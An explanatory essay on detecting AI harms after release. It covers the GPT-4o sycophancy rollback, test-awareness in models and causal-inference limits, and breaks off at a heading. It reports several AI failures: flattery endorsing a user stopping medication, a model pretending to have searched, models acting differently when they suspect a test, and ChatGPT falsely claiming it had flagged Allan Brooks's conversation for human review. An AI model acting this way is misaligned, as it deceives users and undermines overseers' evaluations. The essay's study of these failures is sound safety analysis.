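# Finding the harms of AI after release, without a control group

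## Why some harms of AI are found only after release

Post-deployment monitoring of AI is the collection and study of evidence about how AI systems behave and affect people once they are in general use. It supplements the tests that developers run before release. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) cites older equivalents in other industries. The US Food and Drug Administration follows the effects of medicines on the population and can add warnings or withdraw a product, and transport safety boards investigate accidents. AI adds a difficulty because a developer can release a new version to hundreds of millions of people within two days. Few comparable people then remain without it, so it becomes hard to separate what the system caused from what would have happened anyway.

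### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million users a week. The rollout finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the company's fullest account of what followed. The update combined several changes, meant among other things to make better use of user feedback, the chatbot's memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal, drawn from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, to reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, a model writes responses, reward signals score them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Each change had looked like an improvement on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward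 signal, which had kept flattery in check.

The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it pleased users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI said it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

None of OpenAI's formal checks stopped the update. Offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of test questions, covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares users of a new version with users of the old one, and the people who tried the update seemed to like it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former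 employees, reports that this version won on users' preference and on how often they came back each day. Some of the staff who chat with each model before launch, an exercise the company calls a "vibe check", said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI's decision-makers weighed these few experts' impressions against the favourable numbers and launched the update.

Users complained about the ChatGPT update at once. *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, a BBC report by Gerken, describes a user who said ChatGPT told them it was "so proud" of them for stopping their medication. Another user shared praise from ChatGPT for getting angry at someone who had asked for directions. ChatGPT also praised a user who said they had diverted a trolley to save a toaster at the cost of several animals. The evidence for these cases was users' posts and screenshots, and OpenAI declined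 to comment on the medication case. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, and on Monday 28 April it began a full rollback that took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its launch process, although its published guidelines discouraged the behaviour and its researchers were already studying emotional reliance. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. Methods for testing sycophancy existed, since OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI said that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team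 responsible for the chatbot's tone had opened a Slack channel to discuss it.

The rollback only partly fixed the problem. OpenAI restored a version from late March, which was among "the last couple of" updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, described as too sycophantic. Since March, Altman and other company leaders had been receiving strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Users noticed the obvious, easily quoted form of the fault within a weekend, but a milder form had been in use for about a month and became the default again after the rollback. OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress, and it had no count of how many people the milder form affected. The complaints showed how the model behaved, but they could not establish whether that behaviour made anyone ill.

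### Rare failures and the rule of three

OpenAI would probably have found the sycophancy if it had tested for it, because the behaviour was common. Other failures are so rare that even tests designed to find them miss them.

Suppose a model fails in a proportion p of conversations, each independent of the others. The chance that n test conversations contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate still plausible, by the usual statistical standard, after a test with no failures. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, the rule first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, and regulators require companies to use it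 for side effects that never occurred in a trial.

According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a typical evaluation set has hundreds to thousands of queries, while a model in use receives billions a day. The table applies the rule to a service with a billion conversations a day.

| Tests with no failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures a day at that rate |
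|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |

Testers need about three million test conversations for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in a million conversations. In a service with a billion conversations a day, the same failure happens around a thousand times a day. A billion is a round number, but a reasonable one for the largest services. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* gives 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT alone in mid-2025, when it had more than 700 million weekly users. eWEEK's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026) puts the number of users at about 900 million by February 2026.

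The rule holds only if the tests resemble real use and the testers would recognise the failure when it happened. OpenAI would have learned nothing about flattery by testing its model on another million mathematics problems. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper for medical reviewers, therefore advises them to ask of any report of zero events how thoroughly the researchers searched, how many patients they followed, and for how long.

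Developers have found ways to learn more from a limited number of tests. Jones and colleagues estimate the probability that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour, instead of recording whether a single answer was bad. Many queries have a small probability above zero, and the highest probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows. After the transformation −log(−log p), the level that only the top 1/n of queries reach lies close to a straight line when plotted against log n. A line through the ten highest values in a test can therefore be extended to larger numbers of queries. In forecasts of misuse from 900 queries to 90,000, the estimate was within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. However, Jones and colleagues checked extrapolations across at most three orders of magnitude, and going from a thousand tests to a billion conversations takes six.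 The method also assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as real ones.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tried to predict how often an unreleased model would misbehave after release. They took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the unreleased model write the next response. Where the frequency of a misbehaviour later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, against 54% for the company's existing set of deliberately difficult prompts. But its forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. The largest error was for a behaviour in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run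 a search, which was forecast at 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and occurred at a rate of 35.2 after release. The simulation is also likely to miss very rare events. The paper's example is a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which would have only about a one in ten chance of appearing in a simulation of a million.

### Harms outside a single conversation

The simulation examines one response at a time, so it can't find harms that don't appear in any single response. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a proposal for evaluating AI over its whole period of use, lists dependency, the replacement of human company and the loss of skills among the harms that can be found only by continuous monitoring. People also change how they use AI over time. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), people send 50% more messages a day six months after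 signing up than they did at the start, and have tried twice as many kinds of task. A trial that follows new users for only a week or two therefore misses their later, heavier and more varied use.

People also find uses that the testers did not have in mind. OpenAI said one of the biggest lessons of the GPT-4o episode was how many people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had not seen as much even a year before. This may not have been a complete surprise. In 2020 OpenAI's staff had already argued about Replika, an app built on the company's technology whose users fell in love with their chatbots. Gretchen Krueger, who then worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." But a company can foresee such a harm without knowing how many people will use the product that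 way, or how heavily.

Other effects depend on what surrounds the model. Stein and colleagues note that connecting it to other tools can extend its abilities unpredictably, and so can the way institutions adopt it. In their recruitment example, if many employers screen applications with the same few systems, a bias that would have denied an applicant one interview could deny the same person nearly all of them. A test of the model alone would reveal the bias but not how many employers' decisions it affected. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that most assessments still examine models in isolation, and that few beyond basic adversarial testing involve representative numbers of people.

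Finally, a test can affect its own result if the model recognises it and behaves differently. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own behaviour into tests and real use, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from each kind of conventional test as tests, against 5.38% of real conversations. Most of the tests were recognisable by their format, such as exam-style questions. A model that can tell the difference when asked may not act on it, and the evidence on whether models do is mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark that follows models from chat to the control of simulated robots, three open-weight models with visible reasoning all acted unsafely less often when their reasoning mentioned a possible test. One of them did so 24% of the time when it mentioned a test and 39% when it did not. Yet the researchers saw no systematic influence on outcomes, and in one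 episode the model noted that it was in a simulation and carried out the hazardous instruction anyway. The lower rates may also arise because the scenes that raise suspicion are the most blatantly dangerous ones, which a model would be more likely to refuse in any case.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written with the guidance of more than 100 experts, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the problem that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be after release. It also notes that models now distinguish tests from real use more often than they did a year earlier.

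### Control groups, counterfactuals and rates

Evidence from real use closes part of this gap, but some of the harms it records may have happened anyway. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a plan to follow 1,250 patients who received a painkiller. By the rule of three, finding no liver problems among them would have put the true rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But emergency patients sometimes develop liver problems whatever painkiller they receive, and the researchers expected about 16 cases. A count above zero would have meant little by itself, so they added a similar number of patients who did not get the drug.

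Like liver problems, most of the harms that people attribute to AI can also occur without it. Loneliness, delusions, lost jobs and poor exam results all existed before chatbots. To judge whether an AI system has added to them, an investigator needs to know the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same people without the system, including whatever they would have used instead. Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain at midnight might otherwise have rung a doctor or gone back to sleep, and the chatbot's effect differs between the two cases. Nobody can observe the counterfactual directly, so investigators usually rely on a control group of similar people who were not exposed to the system, whose outcomes show what would have happened anyway.

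Exposure is the amount of use or contact through which a harm could occur, counted in users, conversations, miles or decisions. Analysts divide a count of harms by exposure, the denominator, to get a rate. Without a denominator, a count can mislead. If reports of harm double in a year in which conversations triple, the number of reports per conversation has fallen by a third. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) makes this point about the rising monthly totals in a public database run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Those totals reflect growth in media attention and deployment, as well as any change in how often a given amount of use does harm.

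Confounding is a difference between users and non-users that affects the outcome and so can be mistaken for an effect of the system. The same problem arises when comparing heavy and light users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that, in research OpenAI carried out with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the people who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already unhappy may have talked to the chatbot more, and the averages would look the same in either case.

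In the days before 24 April 2025, users still on the old version of ChatGPT served as a control group for OpenAI's update. The A/B test failed to catch the update's sycophancy because it measured approval and return visits, which sycophancy improves. Once the rollout was complete, that control group no longer existed. Investigators could still compare users with non-users, but the two groups differ in many ways. They could also compare the same users before and after the update, but other things in those users' lives would have changed too. AI may also affect non-users, because one person's use can change another's outcomes. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that researchers should measure AI exposure as routinely as diet or screen time, and should account for "ambient" exposure, which complicates any comparison of the periods before and after mass adoption. The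 model itself may also change before a study ends.

### The evidence that remains

Investigators have only partial sources. Users, journalists, doctors and lawyers report individual cases, and public databases collect these as incidents, which are events in which an AI system is alleged to have caused or contributed to harm. A cluster of similar reports can amount to a signal, a pattern that calls for investigation but does not establish the cause. The emails Altman received in March 2025 were an early signal. Such reports can reveal a harm that nobody had thought to look for, but they seldom include the total number of users or conversations needed to calculate how often it occurs.

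Companies hold the denominators needed to calculate rates of harm in their usage telemetry, the records they collect automatically about how people use their systems. These records can show how often a type of conversation occurs, but rarely what happened to the person afterwards. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) proposes software that continuously checks chatbot responses for known psychological risk factors. This would fill a gap between tests before release, which are finite by design, and studies of outcomes, which arrive only after harm has accumulated. The risk factors describe the AI's behaviour, and researchers have not yet established which of them predict harm to users. For some products, the law requires post-market surveillance, the systematic collection and analysis of safety data after a product goes on sale.

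Some comparisons are still possible. Researchers can compare users with non-users and adjust for the differences they know about. They can also look for natural experiments, in which something unrelated to people's own choices, such as a ban or an outage, changes who is exposed. Providers can withhold a new version or feature from a randomly chosen group of users, called a holdback group. This provides a true control group, at least for the effects of that change, but only the provider can do it, and it has to plan ahead.

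The broadest survey of current monitoring is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. It draws on three workshops with government and outside experts in the spring of 2025 and a review of 87 papers. It sorts monitoring into six categories: a system's functions, its infrastructure, its interactions with people, its security, its compliance with rules and its large-scale impacts. Workshop participants agreed that monitoring after release is necessary, but the survey describes best practices, validated methods and even a common vocabulary as "nascent".

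Practitioners in the study by Rao and colleagues said that it was often unclear "what exactly to monitor and how". They complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage and that telemetry is underused. Following a system's performance over long periods is expensive, and teams often lack an agreed baseline for measuring deterioration. Commercial incentives discourage disclosure. The study recorded what practitioners named as problems, so it cannot show how common each problem is or which companies do better. It also covered only AI systems and their immediate surroundings, leaving out the broader social and economic indicators where slow and diffuse harms would be most likely to show.

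Ziosi and colleagues, writing a month later, also found monitoring to be largely voluntary, fragmented and weakly standardised. Access to data is a large part of the difficulty. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* compares AI companies to drug makers, which must monitor their products after release, but AI companies control the data that outsiders would need to study their products. Governments also face what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may entrench measures that do not work, and if they wait for conclusive data, the harm may already have spread.

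## What cannot be known without a control group

The causal effect of a chatbot on a person is the difference between the person's outcome after using it and the outcome they would have had without it. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, wrote this as Yₜ(u) − Y꜀(u), where u is the person, Y is the outcome, t is the treatment and c is the alternative. If Y is 1 for a person who becomes depressed and 0 for a person who does not, an effect of 1 means the chatbot caused the depression, 0 means it made no difference, and −1 means it prevented depression. Because the alternative is part of the definition, a chatbot's effect is always relative to a particular alternative.

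We can observe how a person fares with a chatbot or without one over a given period, but not both. Holland called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference and described two ways around it. One is to assume that nothing else changes. If a light comes on when someone flicks a switch, it is reasonable to conclude that the switch did it, unless the light was already flickering. The assumption is harder to justify for a chatbot user, whose state of mind changes over months for many reasons.

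Holland's other way is to estimate an average effect instead of the effect on an individual. The average effect is the average outcome if everyone had the treatment minus the average outcome if nobody did, and different people can provide information about each. But an average can hide harm to individuals. *Causal Inference*, a textbook by Hernán and Robins (2020), gives a hypothetical example of heart transplants for 20 members of the family of Zeus. Ten would die if all 20 had the operation, and ten would die if none did, so the average effect is zero. Yet the transplant would kill six who would otherwise have lived and save six who would otherwise have died. Similarly, a chatbot that comforts some people and worsens the delusions of others could leave the average unchanged, so a finding of no average effect would not refute any one family's account.

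### A harmless chatbot that looks harmful

Comparing users with non-users gives the chatbot's average effect only if both groups would have had the same average outcome without it. Suppose that 10% of a population of a million people are lonely, and that the chatbot has no effect on anyone. Of the lonely people, 20% become depressed, compared with 5% of everyone else. Half of the lonely people use the chatbot heavily, compared with 10% of everyone else.

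| | Heavy users | Depressed heavy users | Other people | Depressed others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely | 50,000 | 10,000 (20%) | 50,000 | 10,000 (20%) |
| Not lonely | 90,000 | 4,500 (5%) | 810,000 | 40,500 (5%) |
| Everyone | 140,000 | 14,500 (10.4%) | 860,000 | 50,500 (5.9%) |

An investigator who sees only the bottom row finds that heavy users are about 1.8 times as likely to be depressed. At the same rate as other people, heavy users would have had about 8,200 cases of depression instead of 14,500. The investigator might blame the chatbot for the extra 6,300 or so cases, although it caused none of them. The whole gap comes from loneliness, which affects 36% of heavy users and 6% of other people.

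Any observed gap between users and non-users is the sum of the effect on users and the gap that would have existed anyway. Here the effect is zero and the other part is 4.5 percentage points, but the data show only the total. A larger sample would measure that total more precisely, but it would be just as misleading about the effect.

Even if the chatbot prevented a quarter of the depression among heavy users, 10,875 of them, or 7.8%, would still be depressed. That is about a third higher than the rate among other people, so the chatbot would look harmful even though it was helping. Analysts who had measured loneliness could correct for it by comparing lonely users with lonely non-users, but they could not correct this way for differences they had not measured.

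### Loneliness as cause and consequence

In the example, loneliness came before chatbot use. A survey taken at one time cannot show which came first, so it cannot distinguish harm done by the chatbot from reverse causation, in which loneliness leads people to use it.

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, tried to find out whether loneliness leads to chatbot use or chatbot use leads to loneliness. They surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries repeatedly over 12 months, asking how emotionally isolated they felt and how often they used chatbots for social purposes, including advice on life decisions. People who felt more isolated tended to report more social chatbot use four months later, and people whose use had increased tended to report more isolation at the following survey. This suggests that causation may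 run both ways.

The evidence for harm depended on the measure, though. With a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use no longer significantly predicted a loss of connection. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys. Knowing which change came first makes reverse causation less likely, but it doesn't rule out confounding. Folk and Dunn recorded events such as breakups and house moves, but an unrecorded factor, such as a slowly worsening illness, could have increased both isolation and chatbot use. They called their analyses exploratory and urged caution.

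### What chatbot use replaces

Random assignment deals with both problems because chance decides who uses the chatbot, but researchers must still choose what the other group does instead. Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, argues that this choice can determine whether an effect looks good or bad, as well as how large it is. Similarly, a new drug may do better than a placebo but worse than the existing treatment.

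The clearest example is an experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024). The researchers assigned people recruited online to spend 15 minutes talking to a chatbot built on GPT-3, chatting with a stranger, watching YouTube or sitting alone without a device. Another group talked to the same chatbot but believed it was a person. Participants rated their loneliness before and after, with higher scores meaning they felt lonelier.

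| Activity | People analysed | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 54 | 33.51 | 26.75 | −6.76 |
| Chatbot believed to be human | 32 | 42.70 | 32.83 | −9.87 |
| Stranger | 46 | 38.40 | 31.29 | −7.11 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.89 | 28.82 | −3.07 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.19 | 46.10 | +4.91 |

The chatbot's estimated effect is the difference between the change in loneliness among its users and the change in a comparison group, so it depends on the alternative. The chatbot reduced loneliness by 11.7 points compared with doing nothing and by 3.7 points compared with watching YouTube. Compared with talking to a stranger, there was no benefit. Over 40% of the benefit relative to doing nothing arose because sitting alone made people lonelier. Few people would choose to sit alone doing nothing for a quarter of an hour, so this comparison probably overstates the chatbot's benefit over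 what people ordinarily do.

The numbers are rough. De Freitas and colleagues recruited 601 people and excluded 305 for failing comprehension checks, mostly because of one confusing question, although they report that the results hold when those people are included. The remaining groups were small and differed in loneliness at the start. The fall in loneliness among YouTube viewers narrowly missed statistical significance, but that does not show that YouTube worked less well than the chatbot. Nobody in the experiment spent the time with a friend or relative, the alternative that people worried about AI companions usually have in mind.

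A longer experiment gave a less favourable result. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes the university's trial with 296 first-semester students. For two weeks, each student texted a fellow student they did not know, talked to a chatbot designed as a supportive friend, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a student became less lonely. Students' moods improved more after a chatbot conversation than after journaling, but over the two weeks the chatbot reduced loneliness no more than journaling did. A short-term lift in mood could explain why the 15-minute test gave a better result, although the two experiments also used different chatbots and participants. The researchers noted that students have many chances to meet others and that more isolated people might benefit more.

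Tappin finds the same difficulty in experiments on other kinds of chatbot. In a trial of Therabot, a chatbot designed to treat mental illness, patients improved more over four weeks than people on a waiting list. Being told to wait may make symptoms worse, so a human therapist or a support group would have been a harder comparison. In experiments published in *Science*, people were less willing to apologise after discussing a personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot than with a non-sycophantic one. In one experiment, the researchers had instructed the non-sycophantic chatbot to regard the user as being in the wrong. Without a chatbot, most people would have talked to a spouse or a friend, who may also take their side.

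The *Science* study measured what sycophancy adds, which is still useful to a company deciding how to train a model. Tappin argues that the effect of chatbots on society is a different quantity, and that estimating it requires knowing what people would otherwise have done. That information is scarce because digital records miss what people do offline, and people are unreliable at remembering or predicting their own behaviour. What people would otherwise have done also matters in law, because the European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative systems that lead people to take "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken". According to Tappin, neither the Act nor its guidelines define the alternative to use for this comparison.

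### Effects on other people

The alternatives to AI also change as more people use it. As Tappin observes, the friend someone would once have called may now be busy with a chatbot. So one person who gives up chatbots today does not return to the social life of 2021. Quitting alone can have a different effect from many people quitting together. A user deciding whether to quit needs to know the first effect, and a government deciding whether to restrict chatbots needs to know the second.

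One person's use of AI can change other people's outcomes, a problem statisticians call interference. In an example from Hernán and Robins, Zeus would survive his transplant unless Hera got one too, in which case his distress would kill him. The effect of a transplant on Zeus is therefore undefined unless we specify whether Hera gets one. Standard comparisons assume there is no interference.

Comparing AI users with non-users can mislead when one person's use affects another's outcome, as it does in job applications. Suppose 200 people apply for 40 jobs, and half of them use AI to write their letters. If the AI users get 24 jobs and the others get 16, AI appears to raise an applicant's chances from 16% to 24%. But without AI, the average chance would have been 20%. The users gained four percentage points and the others lost four, so the difference between the groups is twice the users' real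 gain. If all 200 used AI, the average would be 20% again.

AI can also change which applicants get hired. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) used data from Freelancer.com, an online labour platform where employers valued customised applications before language models arrived but not afterwards. It fitted a model of the market to simulate what would happen if written applications no longer revealed anything about ability. In the simulation, workers in the top fifth for ability got hired 19% less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. This is an extreme case, but the results of a second study of the platform are consistent with it. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examined an AI cover-letter tool that the platform gave to some of its workers. After the tool was introduced, the correlation between a tailored letter and a callback fell by 52%, and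 employers relied more on work histories. A skilled applicant who wrote every letter without AI could therefore lose work because of it, yet would count as an unexposed control in a comparison of users with non-users.

In other settings, interference hides an effect instead of exaggerating it. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, cite a Facebook experiment in which a message showed users which of their friends had voted. The message produced about 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 among the users' friends. Comparing people who saw the message with people who did not would have missed more than four-fifths of these votes. The researchers expect spillovers between social media users to push most estimates towards zero, but accept that some will err in the other direction.

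People who never meet can influence each other through a shared model. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a field experiment on a video platform, notes that the recommender learns from all users' behaviour together. If the experiment changes what treated users watch, their data can change the control group's recommendations too. The platform updates its models in batches, which delays this effect but doesn't prevent it. Similarly, if a chatbot is trained on users' ratings, one person's thumbs-up for a flattering answer can shape a later model that everyone uses.

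### Exposure without use

In *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, Harsh Parikh and colleagues take their idea of ambient exposure from research on air pollution. In that field, ambient exposure is the concentration of a pollutant in the shared air, and personal exposure is the amount a person breathes in. Personal AI exposure is a person's own deliberate use, such as asking a chatbot for medical advice. Ambient AI exposure comes from systems that affect people whether or not they use AI, for instance by ranking their search results, scoring their credit applications or deciding how urgently a hospital should see them. In one of the paper's examples, a patient reads a printed newspaper and uses no AI, but their doctor relies on an algorithm for diagnosis.

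Comparing AI users with non-users cannot reveal a harm that affects both groups equally. If AI-written misinformation raised everyone's risk of refusing a vaccine by one percentage point, the difference between the groups would stay the same. Pollution researchers can get around this problem by comparing cities with clean and dirty air. AI offers fewer such contrasts, because one model update can reach millions of people wherever they live. Parikh and colleagues suggest using differences between countries' regulations instead, but those countries also differ in other ways.

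Non-users also tend to have less education than users. In a survey of 1,163 US adults that the paper analyses, 57% used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. Among adults without a high school diploma, 73% rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of those with at least a bachelor's degree. Education is closely linked to health, so AI users would tend to be healthier than non-users even if AI had no effect. Company records can't provide a comparison group because they leave out non-users. Parikh and colleagues compare relying on these records to studying smoking with data only on people who buy cigarettes. They also found no nationally representative survey that links AI use to health outcomes.

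The paper acknowledges that the pollution analogy has limits. AI can improve health as well as damage it, and moderate use might help where heavy use harms. The two kinds of exposure also overlap, since someone can choose to read health advice that an algorithm selected for their feed. The framework is a proposal for research and does not yet include an estimate of how much any ambient exposure affects health.

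When too few non-users remain, researchers can ask some users to stop, but that measures the effect of stopping rather than the effect of use. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that long-time users of Duolingo, a language-learning app, would remain almost as fluent after a week without it, and that it would be wrong to conclude the app had taught them nothing. In an experiment on the social network X, switching from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one had a measurable effect on people's political opinions, while switching the other way did not. If chatbots erode a skill or a friendship over years, a month without them may not bring it back.

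### One name, many versions

"Using ChatGPT" also covers more than one treatment. Hernán and Robins note that if a patient would survive a heart transplant by one surgeon and die under another, the effect of the transplant on him is undefined until someone names the surgeon. Different versions of a treatment don't matter if they all have the same effect. But ChatGPT became more sycophantic and then less so within a few weeks in the spring of 2025, and a study that recorded only hours of use would mix those versions together.

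Chatbots also vary from user to user. They adapt to each user's words, and some remember earlier conversations, so two teenagers who spend an hour a day with the same product may have very different experiences. Parikh and colleagues outline a study that would follow adolescents aged 13 to 17, with no earlier diagnosis of depression, for 12 months to see whether sustained chatbot use leads to depression. They list several difficulties, including that young people prone to depression may seek out chatbots, that chatbot use displaces other activities, and that the chatbot will change between measurements. Results can also date quickly. The GPT-3 model used in the 15-minute loneliness experiment is already several generations old.

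### Prediction models that alter the evidence about them

With chatbots, the main difficulty is finding out what happened to the users. Hospitals do record what happens to the patients whose risks their prediction models estimate, but these models are also hard to check after release, because doctors act on the predictions and their actions change the outcomes.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. When doctors respond to a warning with fluids and drugs and the patient's blood pressure stays up, the warning looks like a false alarm in the record. Suppose such a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without extra treatment. If the warnings lead doctors to give treatment that prevents deterioration in 30 of the 40, only 10 flagged patients deteriorate, and the share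 of warnings that appear correct drops from 40% to 10%.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, measured the size of this error in simulations where the model's real accuracy never changed. When its alerts raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, the apparent share of correct alerts was off by about 65% of its true value. Sensitivity, the share of bad outcomes that the model had flagged in advance, was off by about 40%. A hospital that trusted these figures might withdraw a model that was saving lives. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, add that the bias can change over time. In their example, doctors arrange more follow-up appointments for high-risk patients as they come to trust a model that predicts unplanned returns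 to hospital.

The opposite error, mistaking a harmful model for a good one, is more dangerous. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, it starts using a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth, and reserves the therapy for patients expected to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst outlook, but they respond best to radiotherapy. Suppose that with treatment, 40% of them survived six months, against 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours. When the model leads doctors to stop treating the fast-growing group, survival in that group falls to 20%. This harm widens the gap between the groups, so the model separates survivors from non-survivors better than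 before.

Accuracy after release can therefore rise or fall whether a model is helping or harming. Retraining on recent records can also build the old model's effect on outcomes into the next version. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) gives the example of EuroSCORE2, a score used to estimate patients' risk. A new version fitted directly to current data would estimate each patient's risk after a doctor had seen the old score and perhaps acted on it. A patient kept safe by treatment could then appear not to need it.

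To correct these figures, Ansari and colleagues estimate how many bad outcomes the extra treatment prevented and add them back. The correction worked in their simulations, but it depends on knowing the treatment's true effect, and estimating that from hospital records is again subject to confounding. Hospitals could instead withhold the score from randomly chosen patients and track their outcomes, but this may put those patients at risk once doctors have come to rely on the model.

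## Case reports and incident databases

The first evidence that a new AI system harms people is usually one person's account. A well-documented case report can prove that a failure occurred and show the steps that led to it, but it can't show how often such failures occur or, in most cases, whether the harm would have happened anyway.

### Allan Brooks and ChatGPT

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old father in Toronto with no psychiatric history, came to believe he had discovered a mathematical formula that would change the world. He kept asking ChatGPT whether the discovery was real, and it reassured him more than fifty times, according to Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues, who describe his case alongside several others. Fortune (2025) puts the conversation at more than a million words over 300 hours. Brooks was paranoid for about three weeks before he broke free with help from another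 chatbot, Google's Gemini.

Brooks let Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, analyse the transcripts. Adler (2025) describes in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* how ChatGPT built up Brooks's beliefs that the fate of the world depended on him, that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet, and that signals from his future self were evidence that he could not die. Adler also found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, which suggests that software could have detected the pattern as it happened.

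The firmest finding is that ChatGPT gave Brooks false information when he tried to report the problem. He told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know at once. It replied that it was escalating the conversation for internal review and, when he doubted this, that it had manually triggered a moderation flag. A few hours later, it said the conversation was marked for human review as a serious incident. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot start a human review or see whether automatic systems have flagged a conversation. Showing this failure requires no control group, because the statements were false regardless of what would otherwise have happened to Brooks.

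Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team about the "severe psychological impact" of the experience. The team told him how to change what ChatGPT called him and what it remembered. When he protested, they sent a general message about chatbots' errors and suggested he give bad answers a thumbs-down. His third message got no better response. According to Adler, another distressed user, who died in a confrontation with police in April 2025, had believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives. A second case makes a one-off glitch less likely, but two cases don't show how often this happens.

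It is harder to say whether ChatGPT caused Brooks's delusion. The transcripts show his beliefs growing as the chatbot encouraged them, and a delusion about a formula he discussed with ChatGPT could hardly have taken that form without it. But a person who was about to become delusional might have fixated on something else. The transcripts also can't show how common such episodes are. The public knows about Brooks because he kept his conversations, recovered well enough to complain, and found an interested reporter, all of which could have happened whether ChatGPT had done this to ten people or ten thousand.

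### How drug-safety assessors judge a single case

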